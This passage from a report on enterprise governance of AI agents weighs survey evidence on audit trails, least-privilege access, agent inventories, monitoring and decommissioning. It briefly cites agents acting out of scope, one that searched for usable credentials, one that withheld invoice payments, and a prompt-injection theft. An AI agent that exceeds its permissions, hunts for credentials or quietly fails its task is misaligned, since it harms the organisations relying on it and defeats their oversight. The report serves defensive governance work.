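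O'Reilly's survey is a useful comparison because the company mainly sells books and training, not security products. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which covered 209 security professionals in September 2026. Data leaks through commercial AI tools were a main concern for 49%, and the same share worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, the method used in the $9,500 theft. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly considers that figure too low. The top worry about agents was that they have excessive permissions or no obvious owner.

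### Better evidence about controls

Questions about controls depend less on what a respondent counts as an incident. Three surveys asked whether companies can trace what an agent did. In the permissions survey, 51% could not claim to see and audit every action. In EMA's, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from research by Palo Alto Networks, another security company. All three sponsors may benefit from a high number, but the agreement among their surveys is still some evidence that the problem is common.

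In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents receive just the access their task requires. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 61% must have been confident without giving new agents least-privilege access. Randolph Barr, the CISO of Cequence, thinks this confidence often comes from staff having followed a procedure, not from a technical check of what the agent can do.

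Similar figures from Token Security's survey are weaker evidence. In that survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their agents, and 82% had found agents they hadn't known about. At least half must have given both answers, which the Alliance treats as a contradiction. But some may have become confident because a new search had turned up the agents they were missing.

In EMA's survey, about 11% of organisations give an agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it. This contradicts the common claim, made in Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, that most organisations give agents a copy of human permissions. More organisations (38%) grant broad standing access and review it periodically, which does not solve the manufacturer's problem of 450,000 actions between reviews.

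Evidence that tighter access prevents incidents is weak. BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat* (2026) reports an incident rate of 76% at organisations whose AI systems have excessive permissions and 17% at those that apply least privilege. But companies that restrict access may also run fewer agents or give them safer work, and a company that has just had an incident is more likely to realise that its permissions were excessive.

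### What practitioners changed

Microsoft, which has one of the largest inventories, says its internal IT department tracks more than 100,000 agents. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026), the administrator Mike Powers says the inventory should include each agent's name, type, owner, lifecycle status, and where people created it and use it. The inventory helps the department find duplicate, unused and ownerless agents.

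These fields would help an administrator find the procurement agent and call its owner, but they don't cover which systems the agent could reach, how it behaved in tests or how to stop it. Microsoft sells the registry, Agent 365, so its account is partly promotional.

Microsoft changed how it reviews agents because it had too many to check by hand. Spending only ten minutes on each of 100,000 agents would take one reviewer almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A company with 20 agents can still check each one, and Barr recommends asking what the agent actually does compared with its intended job, and whether it has its own access or inherited its creator's. The second question would also reveal an agent that runs under a clerk's account.

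Michael Scott, the CISO of the data-access company Immuta, goes further, arguing in *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (Zorz, 2026) that agents should be trusted less than the people they work for. Under that rule, an agent working for the finance manager would not get the manager's right to approve $14,000, even with the manager's consent to use the login.

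Some changes come before deployment. Rafael Cavalcanti, chief data officer at the Brazilian bank Bradesco, built a decision tree that classifies AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination has a risk level and a set of controls. The tree is quick to apply and would distinguish the procurement agent from a tool that summarises reports overnight. But its criteria don't cover what the agent could do with its access, so it cannot replace a threat model.

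Other banks describe a change in what they are trying to secure. *Managing the Risks of Agentic AI Requires a Lens of Its Own* (Weldon, 2026) quotes JPMorgan's view that "the challenge is no longer securing models" but securing agents in dynamic, connected environments. A panel at a 2026 Citi summit concluded that isolating an agent in a sandbox is not enough once it can use email or outside services, and that companies need controls on its behaviour while it runs. These statements describe priorities and include no results from the banks' own systems.

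Monitoring seems to have been harder to adapt. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that agents are harder to secure because companies can't establish baselines. Microsoft says its administrators use existing security products to see which data AI tools access and for how long. This can reveal an agent that opens unusual files, but not one that opens the right invoices and fails to pay them.

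Splunk's *The CISO Report* claims that 78% have created dedicated security teams for AI agents. This is hard to reconcile with EMA's finding that 47% lack an automated, central inventory of their agents, unless many of the teams are new or very small.

### What failed and what it cost

Slow approval is one of the clearest failures. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI tools, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the company ends up with agents that nobody has reviewed. In EMA's survey, 68% said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment.

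Postponing the restrictions also fails. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, says that companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Based on the executives' interviews, Amazon recommends the opposite order, as the six agencies do, starting with tight limits and loosening them as the agent proves reliable, as an employer would with a new employee on probation.

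Companies also neglect agents they no longer use. In Token Security's survey, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports EMA's finding that about 30% of pilot projects had stopped, and that many had left behind working credentials and access to production systems. An agent that searches for credentials it can use, as OpenAI's did, might find these.

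Few figures are available for the cost of controlling agents. Help Net Security reports that companies spent 19% of their IT security budgets on insider risk as a whole in 2025, up from 8.2% in 2023. Privileged access management, which restricts and records the use of powerful accounts, saved an average of $6.1 million, and software that analyses users' behaviour saved $5.1 million. These estimates mostly reflect harm caused by people, so the manufacturer could not use them to decide whether to keep a clerk checking its agent's payments.

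Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detection in Trellix's survey, at 46%. Closer monitoring of an agent that reads emails also means closer monitoring of the people who write them. Houston Methodist, a hospital system, took a year to persuade staff that an AI project looked for patterns across the organisation and was not reading their personal messages for management.

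### Practitioners who rely on existing methods

Some practitioners think familiar systems are enough. Charles LaManna, a senior Microsoft executive, argues in Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches Agent 365, a parade of AI agents at Ignite 2025* that companies should manage agents the way they manage people, using systems they already know. Microsoft's IT department has partly done so. Microsoft says the department applies its existing sensitivity labels and data-loss controls to agents and has extended its minimum governance rules to cover them. This makes sense for keeping confidential files away from an agent, because a rule that blocks a file works the same way whether a person or an agent requests it.

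Nandakumara's preferred control is also an old one: an allow-list, enforced from outside the agent, of the systems, data and actions the agent may use. Yet when respondents to the permissions survey chose their two main controls, defining what an agent may do was the least popular option, chosen by only about a quarter. Most of them agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. This supports the view that companies often neglect methods they already have.

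OpenAI gives a reason to doubt that these methods are sufficient. Companies rely on employees to use judgement and ask for help when a task falls outside their role, and on conventional software to follow a path its developers set. Neither assumption is safe with an agent, because it can choose its own steps at the speed of software. Microsoft's experience partly supports this doubt, since its old data controls still worked but it needed a new registry to keep track of its agents.

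Practitioners mainly report excessive access, missing owners and poor records, which are the problems familiar methods help with most. Their accounts provide little evidence about agents that misuse access they are supposed to have, as the agent that withheld the invoices did.
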